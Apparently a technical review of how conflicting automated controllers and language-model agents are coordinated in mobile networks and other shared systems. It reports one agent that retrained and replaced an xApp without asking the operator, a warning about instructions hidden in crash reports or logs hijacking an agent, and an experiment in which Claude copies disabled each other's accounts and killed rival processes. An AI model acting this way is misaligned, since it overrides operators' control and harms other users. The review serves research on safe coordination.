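Adamczyk and Kliks examined what the arbiter had learned in one of its best runs. It always rejected changes to the offset, and it either rejected changes to the other two settings or raised those settings by a step, which slows handovers. In nearly 64% of conflicts it rejected everything. They describe this as a filter against noise, but an engineer could write much the same policy as a fixed rule. They didn't test one, so the comparison can't show whether the neural network was necessary.

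The need for training data is another drawback. Three hours of trial and error would be risky on a live network, and a simulator may differ from the real one. ACCoRD has inputs for only three settings, so adding an xApp that controls a fourth would require a larger model and new training. Preciado Rojas (2022), in *Benefits and Limits of Machine Learning for the Implicit Coordination*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Ilmenau, found that fully learned coordination of load balancing and handover optimization needed a large amount of data. The thesis proposes a hybrid in which explicit formulas find some of the best settings directly and machine learning handles the rest. Preciado Rojas applied it first to load balancing with coverage optimization, and then to load balancing with interference control and energy saving.

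### Does arbitration waste performance?

Erdol, Wang and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *xApp Distillation*, make the main argument against leaving the controllers unchanged. They argue that an arbiter that ignores an xApp's request discards what the xApp has learned, and one that restores an earlier action applies a choice made for a different state of the network. ACCoRD's many rejections give this argument some support, because neither xApp could improve anything whenever ACCoRD blocked every change.

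The argument is weaker against arbiters that can choose a value between two requests or let compatible controllers share a setting. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* draws on practical studies to argue for coordinating xApps from outside, without changing them. It also cites work by Zafar and colleagues on the trade-off, in which closer coordination resolves conflicts better but leaves vendors less independent.

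The experiments do not show how large the loss is. Erdol and colleagues tested joint training and arbitration on the same task, but their team-trained xApps still worked under the basic arbiter. Ko and colleagues compared joint training with rules that had no arbiter, and Adamczyk and Kliks compared arbiters without any joint training. An operator with two long-term suppliers might reasonably pay for joint training if the gain were large. An operator that expects to replace xApps often would have to repeat the training or recalibration each time, and would still need a safeguard for traffic the xApps had never encountered.

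## What changes when the controllers are language-model agents?

A controller trained by reinforcement learning pursues the goal in its reward formula, and changing the goal usually means retraining it. A language model can take a new goal as a sentence. In network management, such a sentence is called an intent. It states the result an operator wants and leaves the settings to the software. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of an intent into five stages: recording the request, translating it into settings, resolving conflicts with other requests, activating the settings, and monitoring whether the network complies.

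By late 2026, researchers had tried language models in four roles:

- translators, which turn an intent into numerical targets or instructions
- supervisors, which choose and configure ordinary controllers
- negotiators, which bargain on behalf of a slice or a customer
- controllers, which read KPIs and change settings themselves

A language model that can call programs to read measurements or change settings is usually called an agent. Most published systems are research prototypes, and some of their parts are planned but not yet built.

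### AgentRAN: from a sentence to a radio setting

Elkael, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRAN*, built a hierarchy of agents and tested it over the air on a private 5G network. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4 with no network-specific training. Two of the three connected devices stood for home broadband, and the third for battery-powered security cameras. Five minutes into the test, the operator announced a life-threatening emergency and requested at least 30 megabits per second for each camera. The system handled this as follows:

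1. A manager agent, which had a list of the other agents and what they could control, wrote a separate instruction for each of two agents. It told the power agent to aim for a stronger camera signal and the scheduling agent to guarantee the 30 megabits.
2. The power agent read recent KPIs about once a second and chose a target signal-to-noise ratio for each device. It could move a target by at most 3 decibels per step, within fixed limits.
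3. The scheduling agent set a maximum data rate for each slice, between 3 and 100 megabits per second.
4. Ordinary programs in the base station carried out these decisions many times a second.

Before the emergency, each device got about 20 megabits per second. The scheduling agent then restricted the broadband devices, and the camera's rate rose to between 30 and 40 megabits per second. About 50 seconds into the emergency, the agent began raising the broadband limit again, and the camera briefly fell below its guaranteed rate. The agent detected this and cut the limit sharply. Elkael and colleagues present the episode as effective feedback control, but the agent was supposed to protect the camera's guaranteed rate, and it found out how high it could set the broadband limit by violating that guarantee.

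In ten runs, the manager's instructions always contained the information the other agents needed. But one manager divided one operator's intent between agents that controlled different settings, so the experiment did not include independently built agents with conflicting goals. Elkael and colleagues leave conflict arbitration to future work.

### E-ARC: a supervisor with a restricted list of actions

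*From RAN Control to Agentic Intelligence* (Aroua, Aravanis and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model less freedom. Its supervisor, E-ARC, can only take actions from a validated list, such as selecting an rApp, configuring it, preparing it for deployment or requesting a test on a digital twin. It cannot change a radio setting directly.

In one example, the operator wants to cut energy use by more than 15% while keeping coverage full and throughput satisfaction above 95%. The supervisor extracts these targets and selects an rApp that predicts traffic and switches off spare carriers (the separate frequency bands on which a site transmits). A second agent tries different settings for the rApp on the twin. The supervisor chooses among the results, and a third agent deploys the rApp and monitors it.

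The chosen settings switch a carrier off when load falls below 20% and back on when it exceeds 30%. The gap between the thresholds works like a deadband. On a month of recorded traffic for one five-carrier site, these settings saved 19.6% of the energy with 95.8% throughput satisfaction. The rApp produced the saving, and the researchers did not compare the supervisor's choice of settings with an engineer's.

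The supervisor also received 50 intents, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was valid, including the choice of agent, tool and settings.

| Language model | Fully correct | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, in the cloud | 85–95% | 1.0–1.1 s |
| About 70 billion parameters, run locally | 60–75% | 1.5–1.8 s |
| About 8 billion | 40–55% | 0.35–0.7 s |
| About 3 billion | 25–40% | 0.16–0.3 s |
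| About 1 billion | 0–15% | under 0.2 s |

GPT-4.1 is old by late 2026, so the top row probably understates what current models can do. The twin can catch a bad setting but is less likely to catch a misread goal. If the supervisor misread a 95% target as 90%, the twin would test against 90% and approve the result.

### What becomes harder for an arbiter

Methods such as PACIFISTA start from a list of the settings each controller changes. AgentRAN's design lets agents discover available network functions while running, so that list could become incomplete. In the radio experiment, however, each agent changed only one kind of setting.

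AgentRAN is also meant to generate new controllers from operating data. In one test of this idea, an agent monitored an xApp that predicted interference. The xApp was 97% accurate on a familiar route, but its accuracy fell to 43% when the phone took a new one. The agent retrained and replaced it without asking the operator, and the new version was 95% accurate on both routes. Any conflict profile of the old xApp would then have been out of date.

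Goals stated in words are another difficulty. After the emergency, AgentRAN's operator said the cameras needed "to save lots of battery", which gives an arbiter no target or tolerance to compare with another controller's. Two agents could also translate the same sentence into incompatible numbers. *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (2026) describes a translation step that produces explicit targets, such as a delay of about 10 milliseconds, and checks them against the network's physical minimum of about 3 milliseconds. This catches impossible requests, but it doesn't catch a feasible target that misinterprets the request.

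The behaviour of language-model agents also varies between runs. AURA's rule-based agents would always respond the same way to the same measurements, but Elkael and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not. A single joint test of two language-model agents is therefore weak evidence that they are compatible.

Language models are also slow for this work. The most accurate ones in the E-ARC test took about a second to answer, which is the upper limit for an xApp's control loop. Designers therefore usually let the language model set targets and leave the fast decisions to ordinary programs. By the time a target takes effect, the measurements behind it may be old, which is one cause of oscillation.

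Agents that read text also create a security problem, because they may follow instructions hidden in it. An ordinary controller can receive false measurements, but it does not treat them as instructions. Gajjar and Shah (2026) warn in *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* that an attacker could hide instructions in a phone's crash report or a system log. An agent that read them might then give the attacker's device priority over all other traffic.

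### Agents that bargain

In exchange, language-model agents can explain what they want and respond to a counteroffer. Few ordinary controllers can do either.

Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025) built Agoran, a marketplace in which each customer of a shared network has its own agent. An optimization program first calculates three offers for dividing the network's resources, none of which can be improved for one goal without worsening another. The agents discuss the offers and each picks one, with a mediator to help them agree. Each message gets a rule-based trust score, and a separate agent can issue warnings, fines or credits. The network then applies the agreed offer.

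On a private 5G testbed, bargaining over an optimizer's three offers raised the negotiated throughput of broadband slices by 37% and cut the negotiated delay of low-latency slices by 73%, compared with fixed settings. This comparison does not isolate the value of bargaining, because a simple formula for choosing among the same offers might have achieved much of the gain. Small models negotiated fairly well. One with 8 billion parameters reached about 86% of GPT-4.1's decision quality and settled in 5.2 seconds, and one with 1 billion reached about 78% in 1.3 seconds.

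The format of a negotiation can favour one side. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025) has two slice agents divide bandwidth and computing power over several rounds, because a single round would favour whichever agent moved first. More rounds take more time and give the agents more chances to fail. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) includes a negotiation log in which the radio agent at one point failed to produce a valid message.

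In *xTRUCE* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the agents negotiate with an arbiter that assumes their proposals may be wrong. An agent can request a result, such as a data rate, but cannot choose the settings. The arbiter never relaxes physical limits or the operator's fixed rules. Within those, it takes the operator's priority classes in order and minimizes

*Σ weight × (shortfall from target)²*

for each class. It keeps the result for the higher classes almost unchanged while it works on the lower ones. Each agent then receives a "conflict certificate" that lists which targets the network missed, by how much, and which limits prevented a better result. The arbiter never waits for a language model. It uses the latest valid proposals, which expire after two decision periods in the prototype.

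Xia and colleagues tested the certificates in simulation with two agents that began with impossible targets. ChatGPT-5.6's initial target was 20 megabits per second for users, and Claude Sonnet 5's was to hold power use to 50 watts. Each agent had 16 rounds to revise its target, and the researchers repeated the test 20 times. The table shows the average share of rounds in which the target was still impossible to meet.

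| Feedback to the agent | ChatGPT-5.6, data rate | Claude Sonnet 5, power |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 24% | 29% |
| Only whether the target was met | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

With certificates, ChatGPT typically reached a feasible target after one round and Claude within three. Claude took longer because it first set its limit at exactly the power the network had just used, so a normal fluctuation exceeded it. A small margin would have prevented this.

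The agents succeeded by asking for less, and the certificate stated the reduction needed. A fixed rule that subtracted the reported shortfall and left a margin might have done as well, but Xia and colleagues did not test one. The experiment does show that models from two companies can use the same structured feedback without joint training.

The researchers tested the arbiter's safety with scripted agents and deliberately corrupted some of the agents' proposals. Sending the most demanding requests straight to the network broke a physical limit in at least 85% of decision periods. Scaling the settings down to fit the physical limits prevented this, but left at least one protected user below the guaranteed rate in 65 to 92% of periods. xTRUCE never broke a physical limit or left a protected user below the guaranteed rate. The simulations included only networks in which the guaranteed rates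 were achievable.

### Agents that diagnose conflicts

Language models can also look for conflicts among ordinary controllers. Gajjar and Shah cite work by Kwon and Zhang (2026) on generative agents that detect and mitigate xApp conflicts. *Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (Li, Wu and Simeonidou, 2026) describes an early version of another such system, which used GPT-5 to choose among 14 simulated xApps. To imitate products from different vendors, the researchers gave some xApps the same purpose but different control conventions. They scored the choices against answers they had written in advance.

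*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, measured the effect on network KPIs instead. It simulated a network with 17 xApps, each of which improved its own KPI when it ran alone. In each of ten cases, new intents arrived while others were already in force. One agent decided which new intents to admit and which xApps would serve them. If a KPI then missed its target over a two-minute window, a second agent identified the likely causes, named the type of conflict and advised the first agent on its next attempt. The system could make up to ten attempts per case.

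The ten cases contained 29 new intents, six of them impossible by design. A case counted as compliant only if every existing and admitted intent met its targets. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Language model | Version | Compliant cases (of 10) | New intents admitted | Attempts per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Full | 9.0 | 15.4 | 2.16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | No diagnosis | 8.4 | 14.2 | 3.28 |
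| GPT-OSS 120B | No step-by-step instructions | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.90 |
| Qwen 72B | Full | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.88 |
| Qwen 72B | No diagnosis | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.76 |

Diagnosis helped the weaker model much more than the stronger one. Results also varied between runs. The standard deviation for the full GPT-OSS version was 3.8 admitted intents, and in one case Qwen found a compliant arrangement in only one of five runs.

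None of the earlier methods admitted more than one new intent in total. A version of PACIFISTA admitted none with a strict severity limit and one with a looser limit, but the looser limit kept only one case compliant. However, these methods allowed only one decision, made before deployment, while the agents could try something, measure the result and try again. The researchers did not test a simple search with the same ten attempts. On a live network, each failed attempt could also give someone two minutes of poor service.

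Li and colleagues also ran the agents on a real cell with two devices and encountered an implicit conflict. One xApp was holding a device to 2 megabits per second by adjusting its PRB quota every three seconds. A new intent specified a cap of 4 on the device's coding level, which determines how much data each transmission carries. The catalogue listed no settings or KPIs shared by the first xApp and the one applying the cap, but the coding level stayed at 9. The diagnosis agent found that both xApps wrote to the same control record, so each quota update erased the cap. The cap worked when tested alone. The agents tried another xApp, which also failed, and then rejected the intent. The diagnosis was useful, but the agents could not repair the fault, which an engineer might have fixed by sending both values in one command.

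### A free hand or a fixed catalogue?

Gajjar and Shah want language models to become the main orchestrators, with today's specialized controllers as their tools. They argue that a controller with one numerical goal cannot read a vendor's manual, interpret an operator's priorities or diagnose an unfamiliar fault. They also argue that such controllers keep undoing each other's work without an overseer. They answer concerns about speed by saying that large models would work only on the slower platform. Critics also worry about invented or faulty commands, and Gajjar and Shah reply that software should treat a model's output as a proposal and check it against formal rules and a digital twin.

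This position paper does not present a built system. Its one experiment measured how an agent handled log files in a test of network equipment. With all the logs in its prompt, the agent got every answer wrong. With a general-purpose retrieval tool, it was accurate but used over 1.6 million tokens (the units of text a model processes). A telecom-specific tool cut token use by about 81%. The experiment supports preparing an agent's input carefully, but it did not involve conflicts between controllers.

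*Objective-Aware Policy Orchestration for O-RAN Service Provisioning* (Racedo, Jaumard and colleagues, 2026) argues that an unconstrained language model should not change a network's configuration directly, because its actions may be infeasible or unsafe. The paper's own selector, which uses no language model, chooses one of four approved policies for routing and placing services in each time window, based on the operator's current objective, recent KPIs and a traffic forecast. Its scoring formula ranks any result that breaks a hard limit below every result that does not.

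The better of two learned selectors scored 0.751, compared with 0.720 for the best single policy and 0.705 for fixed selection rules. The other learned selector scored 0.685, so a safe catalogue did not guarantee good choices. The evaluation started every policy from the same network state, so it could not show what happens when one choice affects the next.

Both sides would keep specialized controllers for the detailed work and check a model's decisions before they take effect, and Racedo and colleagues plan to add a language model to translate the operator's goals. The two sides differ on what an agent may do when nothing in the catalogue fits. In the coding-level case, an agent with permission to write its own command might have satisfied both intents or disrupted the service that was already working.

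A catalogue makes each action easier to test, but it does not prevent conflicts between actions. All 17 of Li and colleagues' simulated xApps passed when tested alone, but many combinations failed. Two supervisors with separate catalogues would need an arbiter, just as two xApps do. None of these experiments compared the same agent with a fixed catalogue and with free choice of actions, so they cannot show how much a catalogue reduces performance or how many failures it prevents.

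## What has been shown outside simulation?

Operators have used SON functions on live networks for more than a decade and now run rApps too, but they have published little about how these controllers affect one another. The most detailed measurements of conflicts over real radio links come from laboratories, where researchers ran a few controllers on one cell for minutes at a time.

### Operators' experience with SON functions

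Around 2015, several operators presented trial results at an industry conference. According to The Mobile Network's *Five SON trends to think about*, Telecom Italia Mobile (TIM) tested centralized SON, in which the functions run on a central server, and switched on the function that maintains each cell's list of neighbours. Dropped calls fell almost to zero on a network that was already well optimized. Orange said that in its trials the same function typically halved the number of missing neighbours and improved the dropped-call rate by 5 to 10%. These results cover only one function, so they do not show what happens when a load balancer and a handover optimizer are moving the cell borders at the same time.

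TIM also had trouble connecting the system to its older management software and making it follow company policies. One policy barred automating certain network settings, which the conference report does not list. A ban like this prevents direct conflicts between programs over those settings, but engineers then have to tune them.

Cisco found several cases in which field engineers had disabled a base-station vendor's neighbour-list tool because neighbours kept going on and off the list, or because the tool added cells that were too far away. Many engineers maintained the lists by hand instead, which took more than 30 minutes a day. Cisco was selling a competing product, so it had a reason to stress the other tool's faults. It also did not identify why neighbours kept going on and off the list. Two controllers could cause this, but so could a single tool that acts on old measurements or has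 no deadband.

Cisco also found many remotely adjustable antennas whose tilt nobody had changed since the first optimization, because the process took so long. Two controllers are therefore very unlikely to have made conflicting changes to the tilt of those antennas.

Ben Jemaa, Frenzel and colleagues (2013) explained why operators sometimes found it hard to quantify the benefits of SON in *Integrated SON Management Requirements and Basic Concepts*, written for SEMAFOUR, a European research project whose members included Orange and Telefónica. Introducing SON affected many people and processes, and operators had outsourced many of the tasks to manufacturers or other companies. The number of functions was growing, nobody coordinated them, and different manufacturers had designed them on different assumptions. Operators wanted to see each change and its effect on performance, and to be able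 to undo harmful ones. A record of changes and their effects would also help to separate conflicts from other causes of a bad KPI.

### rApps and the platforms that host them

In July 2025, AT&T put an independent company's rApp on its live network after rigorous testing (RCR Wireless News, *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform*, 2025). This was a step forward for Open RAN because one company's program was optimizing the network through another company's platform. But the deployment involved only one rApp, so it doesn't show how two would work together.

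By October 2026, AT&T and Verizon were reporting that AI-based features had improved throughput, coverage and spectrum use (Tomás, 2026, *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*). *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)* (Blackman, 2026) describes closed-loop systems at Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile that work within limits set by people. Controllers can still conflict when overall performance improves. In the SOCRATES simulation, the uncoordinated pair left far fewer users unsatisfied than no automation did, but made handovers worse.

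Most large operators still describe their automation as partial. *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 50 of them, conducted for Ericsson, which sells a platform for rApps. On a network autonomy scale that goes up to Level 5, 58% of the operators were at Level 2 and 14% at Level 3, but 94% planned to have agentic AI orchestrate several rApps within two years. An engineering lead at a North American operator said that outage compensation already ran without people. When a site fails, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells and "we just let it run". Outage compensation is one of the three controllers in 3GPP's worked example of a clash over one antenna, but the engineering lead's published comment does not cover other controllers that use the same antennas.

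The commercial platforms rely mainly on simple rules. Ericsson's *Why managing conflict between rApps is vital for RAN automation at scale* lists features that its platform "will support":

- a log of what each rApp changed, when and where
- limits on the parts of the network that each rApp may change
- a warning when two rApps declare that they use the same settings or KPIs
- a waiting period after a change, which only a higher-priority rApp may break

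This resembles the 4G coordinator's combination of priority and waiting times. Ericsson also plans to use machine learning to find conflicts that nobody has listed. Prasad (2025) explains in *Rakuten Symphony RIC Delivers Real-World RAN Intelligence for MNOs* that Rakuten Symphony's platform resolves conflicts according to the operator's intent and the rApps' priorities, and limits the rate of commands to the network. Prasad says that several uses run together in production but gives no figures for conflicts or their effects. Juniper includes conflict management in both of its RICs.

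In June 2026, a group of companies demonstrated a more elaborate arbiter at a trade event in Copenhagen. TM Forum's *Autonomy breaks without coordination* says the arbiter checks each proposed change against the operator's existing service commitments. If it rejects a change, it returns a reason and the limits for a new attempt, much as xTRUCE does with its certificates. In TelecomTV's *Red Hat and Ericsson tackle conflict in multivendor autonomous networks* (2026), Jörg Niemöller of Ericsson adds that only one program at a time is authorized to act, so that programs cannot keep overwriting each other's settings. The demonstration used the example of a robotics company requesting a network slice in Stockholm that would have taken resources from first responders. Neither account gives measurements from a live network.

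### Two xApps and three phones

Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, measured a direct conflict over the air in a Virginia Tech laboratory. They used open-source 5G software, a software-defined radio and three Samsung phones. The cell had two slices, A and B, and two xApps that each set the slices' shares of the PRBs every 10 seconds. One xApp always requested an equal split. The other favoured slice A and calculated its share as

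*share of A = ½ × (phones in A / all phones + 1 / number of slices)*

With one phone in each slice, this formula also gave 50%, so both xApps made the same request. After a minute, a third phone joined slice A. The formula then gave 7/12, or about 58%, while the other xApp still requested 50%.

The researchers made ten runs of about seven minutes without an arbiter and ten with one. The table leaves out the first minute after the third phone joined. Fluctuation is the standard deviation of a phone's throughput over time, averaged across the phones. All figures are in megabits per second.

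| | Average throughput | Average fluctuation | Fluctuation in the steadiest and least steady runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbiter | 14.2 | 2.96 | 2.18 and 4.88 |
| With arbiter | 15.1 | 0.65 | 0.11 and 1.51 |

The reported 78% cut in fluctuation is correct, and every run with the arbiter was steadier than any run without it. Average throughput was 6% higher with the arbiter, but it varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

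The arbiter rejected every conflicting request from the equal-split xApp. Switching that xApp off would probably have worked as well, but the researchers did not run either xApp alone. The experiment shows that an arbiter can detect and block conflicting commands on a real cell. It is weaker evidence that priority was the right remedy, because the averages combine all three phones, which hides any loss to the phone in slice B.

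The swings were also oddly large. In the least steady of the ten runs, a phone in slice B went back and forth between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. The two xApps were requesting 42% and 50% of the PRBs for that slice, a difference that should change throughput by only about a fifth. Something else probably added to the swings, such as the way the base station handled repeated changes.

### Slices against individual phones

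Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, studied controllers that divide the same capacity at different levels. Their cell used the same model of radio and had five phones and three slices. One xApp moved capacity between the slices about every four seconds. Three copies of another xApp, one per slice, each guaranteed one phone 40% of the cell's capacity.

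These guarantees could never fit, because each was for 40% of the cell, while the slicing xApp capped a slice at 39%, and together they came to 120%. The three copies renewed their guarantees every 15 seconds, and each time the detector could find three guarantees above a cap and one overcommitted cell. In 17 minutes it logged 147 guarantees above a cap and 49 cases of overcommitment, the same three-to-one ratio. It would have logged more if it had not ignored repeats within 20 seconds. The counts therefore reflect the renewal schedule and the detector's settings, and cannot be used to estimate how often xApps conflict in ordinary use.

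The detector also logged 11 "implicit" conflicts, in which a slice's share changed at least four times within a set period. Sinha and colleagues warn that changes in traffic alone could have caused these. They call a conflict "direct" when a slice's guarantee exceeds its cap, but the O-RAN Alliance uses the term differently.

The equipment's behaviour is more informative than the counts. The base station did not treat a slice's cap as a hard limit. During the first 150 cycles, slices exceeded their caps 39% of the time, judging by their measured throughput. Requests that cannot both be met on paper may therefore have a different effect on a real cell. The base station also rejected 11 of the 207 guarantees because phones had reconnected under new identifiers. The detector still counted them because it reads requests, not results. Load was much less regular than in the paper's simulation and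 jumped by tens of percentage points from one cycle to the next.

The slicing xApp left 12 to 33% less demand unmet than a fixed, nearly equal split would have. The researchers calculated the fixed split's result from recorded traffic rather than running it live. They kept arbitration off throughout and did not measure how the conflicts affected the phones' service.

### What the live cells have in common

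Xia and colleagues also tested xTRUCE on a live indoor cell, with four scripted xApps that sent partly corrupted proposals. xTRUCE stayed within every limit, although it missed its 0.1-second deadline in 58 of 540 decisions and had to use a fallback it had already checked. When the most demanding requests went straight to the base station, they stayed within the physical limits only 38 to 69% of the time.

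Scaling requests down to fit the physical limits did much less harm on the live cell than in simulation. At most 9.4% of the resulting settings left the live cell's protected user below the guaranteed rate, whereas in simulation at least one protected user fell below it well over half the time. The live test was easier, with one protected user and a guarantee of 0.5 megabits per second instead of three protected users and 2 megabits per second. But the gap is a good reason not to treat a simulator's failure rates as forecasts.

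In the test by Li and colleagues, quota updates kept erasing the cap on a device's coding level because both xApps wrote to the same control record. A simulator that stores the quota and the cap separately would not reproduce this fault.

The table compares the four experiments. It leaves out AURA's testbed, which simulated the radio link, and the one used for PACIFISTA, which emulates the radio channel between real radios.

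| Experiment | Devices | Conflicting controllers | Comparison | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sultana and colleagues | 3 phones | 2 xApps | No arbiter | 20 runs of about 7 minutes |
| Sinha and colleagues | 5 phones | 1 slicing xApp and 3 copies of a per-phone xApp | None for the conflicts | One run of 17 minutes |
| Xia and colleagues | 4 modems | 4 scripted xApps | Requests sent directly, or scaled down | 540 decisions, 0.1 seconds apart |
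| Li and colleagues | 2 modems | xApps from a catalogue of 5 | The coding-level cap alone | 5 cases |

Each experiment used a single cell, so none could test load balancing against handover optimization, the most studied pair. The researchers wrote the controllers themselves, and the conflicting controllers apparently all followed fixed rules. None of the experiments ran independently trained controllers from different vendors on a real network. The runs were also too short to include a daily traffic cycle or a software update.

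The operators' accounts do not fill these gaps, because none identifies two controllers that clashed on a live network together with the setting involved and the effect on customers. Cisco's story about neighbour lists comes closest, but it may involve only one tool. Commercial platforms could supply better evidence. Ericsson gives an example log entry in which one rApp could not update a cell at 10:03 because another had updated it at 09:54. Counts of such rejections over several months, with the KPIs before and after, would show how often rApps conflict in practice and how much those conflicts matter.

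### Why the record is thin

Researchers attribute some of the missing tests to their equipment. Santos reported in *O-RAN Forensics* (September 2025) that the limitations of current radio software were holding up a test of conflict detection on real network data, and that the group was interested in using simulation or digital twins instead. Xia and colleagues could not test power control on their live cell because the software had no command for it.

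Operators' cautious practices are also well documented. TIM barred the automation of some settings, and the engineers in Cisco's account switched off a tool. Graeme White of the Australian operator Telstra said in 2026 that without conflict management "operators cannot safely turn these capabilities on". But White was promoting the arbiter shown in Copenhagen, and not every operator waits. The North American operator runs its outage compensation without human intervention. Controllers that are off or need human approval produce few conflicts, but none of these sources gives that as the reason for the lack of reports.

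Another likely reason is that vendors coordinate their own controllers in private. Xia and colleagues say that a single vendor reconciles its control logic when it designs the system. Bandh (2013) notes in *Coordination of autonomic function execution in Self-Organizing Networks* that many management interfaces were proprietary. Bandh tested a coordinator with real SON algorithms, but ran them on a commercial simulator. Vendors may have seen conflicts and kept the results to themselves, but this is an inference.

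Conflicts may also do too little visible damage to prompt an incident report. Bandh expected them to degrade service, and Ericsson warns that rApps could make a network worse without the operator knowing why. Neither says this is why reports are missing, but the experiment by Sultana and colleagues makes it plausible. The conflict made throughput more than four times as variable but barely changed the average, so an operator that checked only averages would probably have missed it.

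## Which lessons carry over to AI agents in other shared systems?

Companies now let AI agents edit shared code, manage cloud servers, spend from common budgets and make bookings. These agents can undo each other's work just as a load balancer and a handover optimizer do. Whether the telecom remedies would help depends on five conditions that a mobile network mostly meets:

- One owner can rank the controllers' goals.
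- The owner has a list of the settings that controllers can change.
- The goals are numbers that the owner can measure.
- The owner can reverse a bad change.
- Every change reaches the system by a single path, where an arbiter can stop it.

The table gives the typical situation for AI agents, though individual systems differ.

| Shared system | One owner | Known settings | Numerical goals | Reversible changes | Single path |
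|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's code | Yes | Files yes, side effects no | Partly, through tests | Until release | If all changes go through one merge process |
| Cloud servers | Usually | Yes | Often (load, cost) | Mostly, but not deleted data | If agents lack their own administrator access |
| Shared budget | Yes, but users' priorities differ | Yes | Spending yes, value of the work rarely | No | If one account pays for everything |
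| Email, calendar and booking accounts | Often several | Partly | Rarely | Often not | Rarely |

### What fails when a condition is missing

Someone must have the authority to rank the agents under fixed priority, or to set the weights under a weighted compromise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents under one organization, agents from several organizations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no common authority. A company can leave the first and safest setting without noticing, for example when a customer sends an AI agent to use a booking system built for humans.

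*MPAC* (2026) is a protocol for agents with different owners. Each agent announces what it plans to do, and a coordinator reports overlaps before anything changes. An agent can dispute the report, and unresolved conflicts can go to a higher level. This is similar to asking the 4G coordinator for permission, except that the owners must first agree on whose decision to accept.

A conflict graph like PACIFISTA's needs a fixed list of settings, and an agent that can run any command on a computer has no such list. *LeaseGuard* (2026) puts a broker between choosing an action and executing it. The broker converts the names of files and processes to a standard form, so an agent cannot bypass another agent's reservation by using a different name for the same thing. It also blocks any operation it does not recognize, which is safe but limits agents to actions that someone has anticipated.

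A complete list would still not reveal every harmful combination. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a control system for company agents, gives the example of a service that has three servers and needs two. Two agents are each approved to take a different server out of use. Each approval is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the service with only one server. Locking each server would not help because the agents are working on different ones. The arbiter needs a rule about the whole service, which *KedgeFlow* leaves to future versions.

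The compatibility test and the Nash rule need numerical goals, which a request to make code "easier to maintain" does not supply.

Many telecom methods also rely on trying a change and reversing it if a KPI gets worse. An agent cannot unsend an email or recover money it has spent, so the arbiter has to check such actions beforehand. The arbiter also has to determine whether an action took place, because repeating a payment request that got no reply may pay the bill twice. *KedgeFlow* therefore treats an unconfirmed action as one that may have taken effect, and compares it with later observations before releasing the capacity reserved for it.

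An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows what can happen without a single path. Three copies of a Claude model had to convert the same program, each to a different programming language, and did not know about one another at first. Their access to the shared machine let them disable each other's accounts and run scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and they did both. An arbiter would be little use if agents could disable it too. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

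Some designs for cloud and data-center agents would block these other routes. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared layer that coordinates simultaneous changes to the same cloud resources. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) adopts nearly the whole telecom pattern. In its design, agents for computing, power, cooling and optical links submit proposals, and a digital twin must validate each action before it reaches the equipment.

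### A worked example with servers

Suppose a company runs a website on identical cloud servers. A reliability agent adds servers when they get too busy, and a cost agent removes them when they are underused. The website has enough work to keep 12 servers fully busy, and

*average use = work / number of servers*

so with 15 servers, average use is 80%. The reliability agent's target is 60% and the cost agent's is 75%. The compatibility test requires their tolerances to add up to at least 15 percentage points.

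| Tolerance of each agent | Range both accept | Number of servers that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | None | None |
| 8 points | 67–68% | None (17 servers give 70.6%, 18 give 66.7%) |
| 10 points | 65–70% | 18 |

With a tolerance of 8 points, the agents pass the test, but no whole number of servers satisfies both agents, as happened with PRBs in the single-cell simulation. The company therefore sets the tolerance at 10 points.

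A new server takes 180 seconds to start, and the agents read an average over the last 60 seconds. They decide every 15 seconds, the default interval given in *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the Kubernetes documentation for a widely used program that adjusts capacity automatically. These delays add up to as much as 255 seconds, so a dwell time of 300 seconds is long enough.

Without a dwell time, a reliability agent that added one server at every decision would request 16 servers before average use fully reflected the first one, although it needed only three. With 31 servers, average use would fall to 39%, and the cost agent would start removing servers.

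The arbiter allows a change if the last one was at least five minutes ago and the expected use is between 65% and 70%. It lets the reliability agent skip the five-minute wait when use exceeds 90%. The table gives work as the number of servers it would keep fully busy.

| Time (min:s) | Work | Proposal | Expected use | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 12 | Reliability agent: 15 to 18 servers | 67% | Admit |
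| 0:15 | 12 | Reliability agent: 18 to 21 | 57% | Reject: too soon, and use would be too low |
| 20:00 | 10 | Cost agent: 18 to 13 | 77% | Reject: at least 15 needed |
| 20:15 | 10 | Cost agent: 18 to 15 | 67% | Admit |
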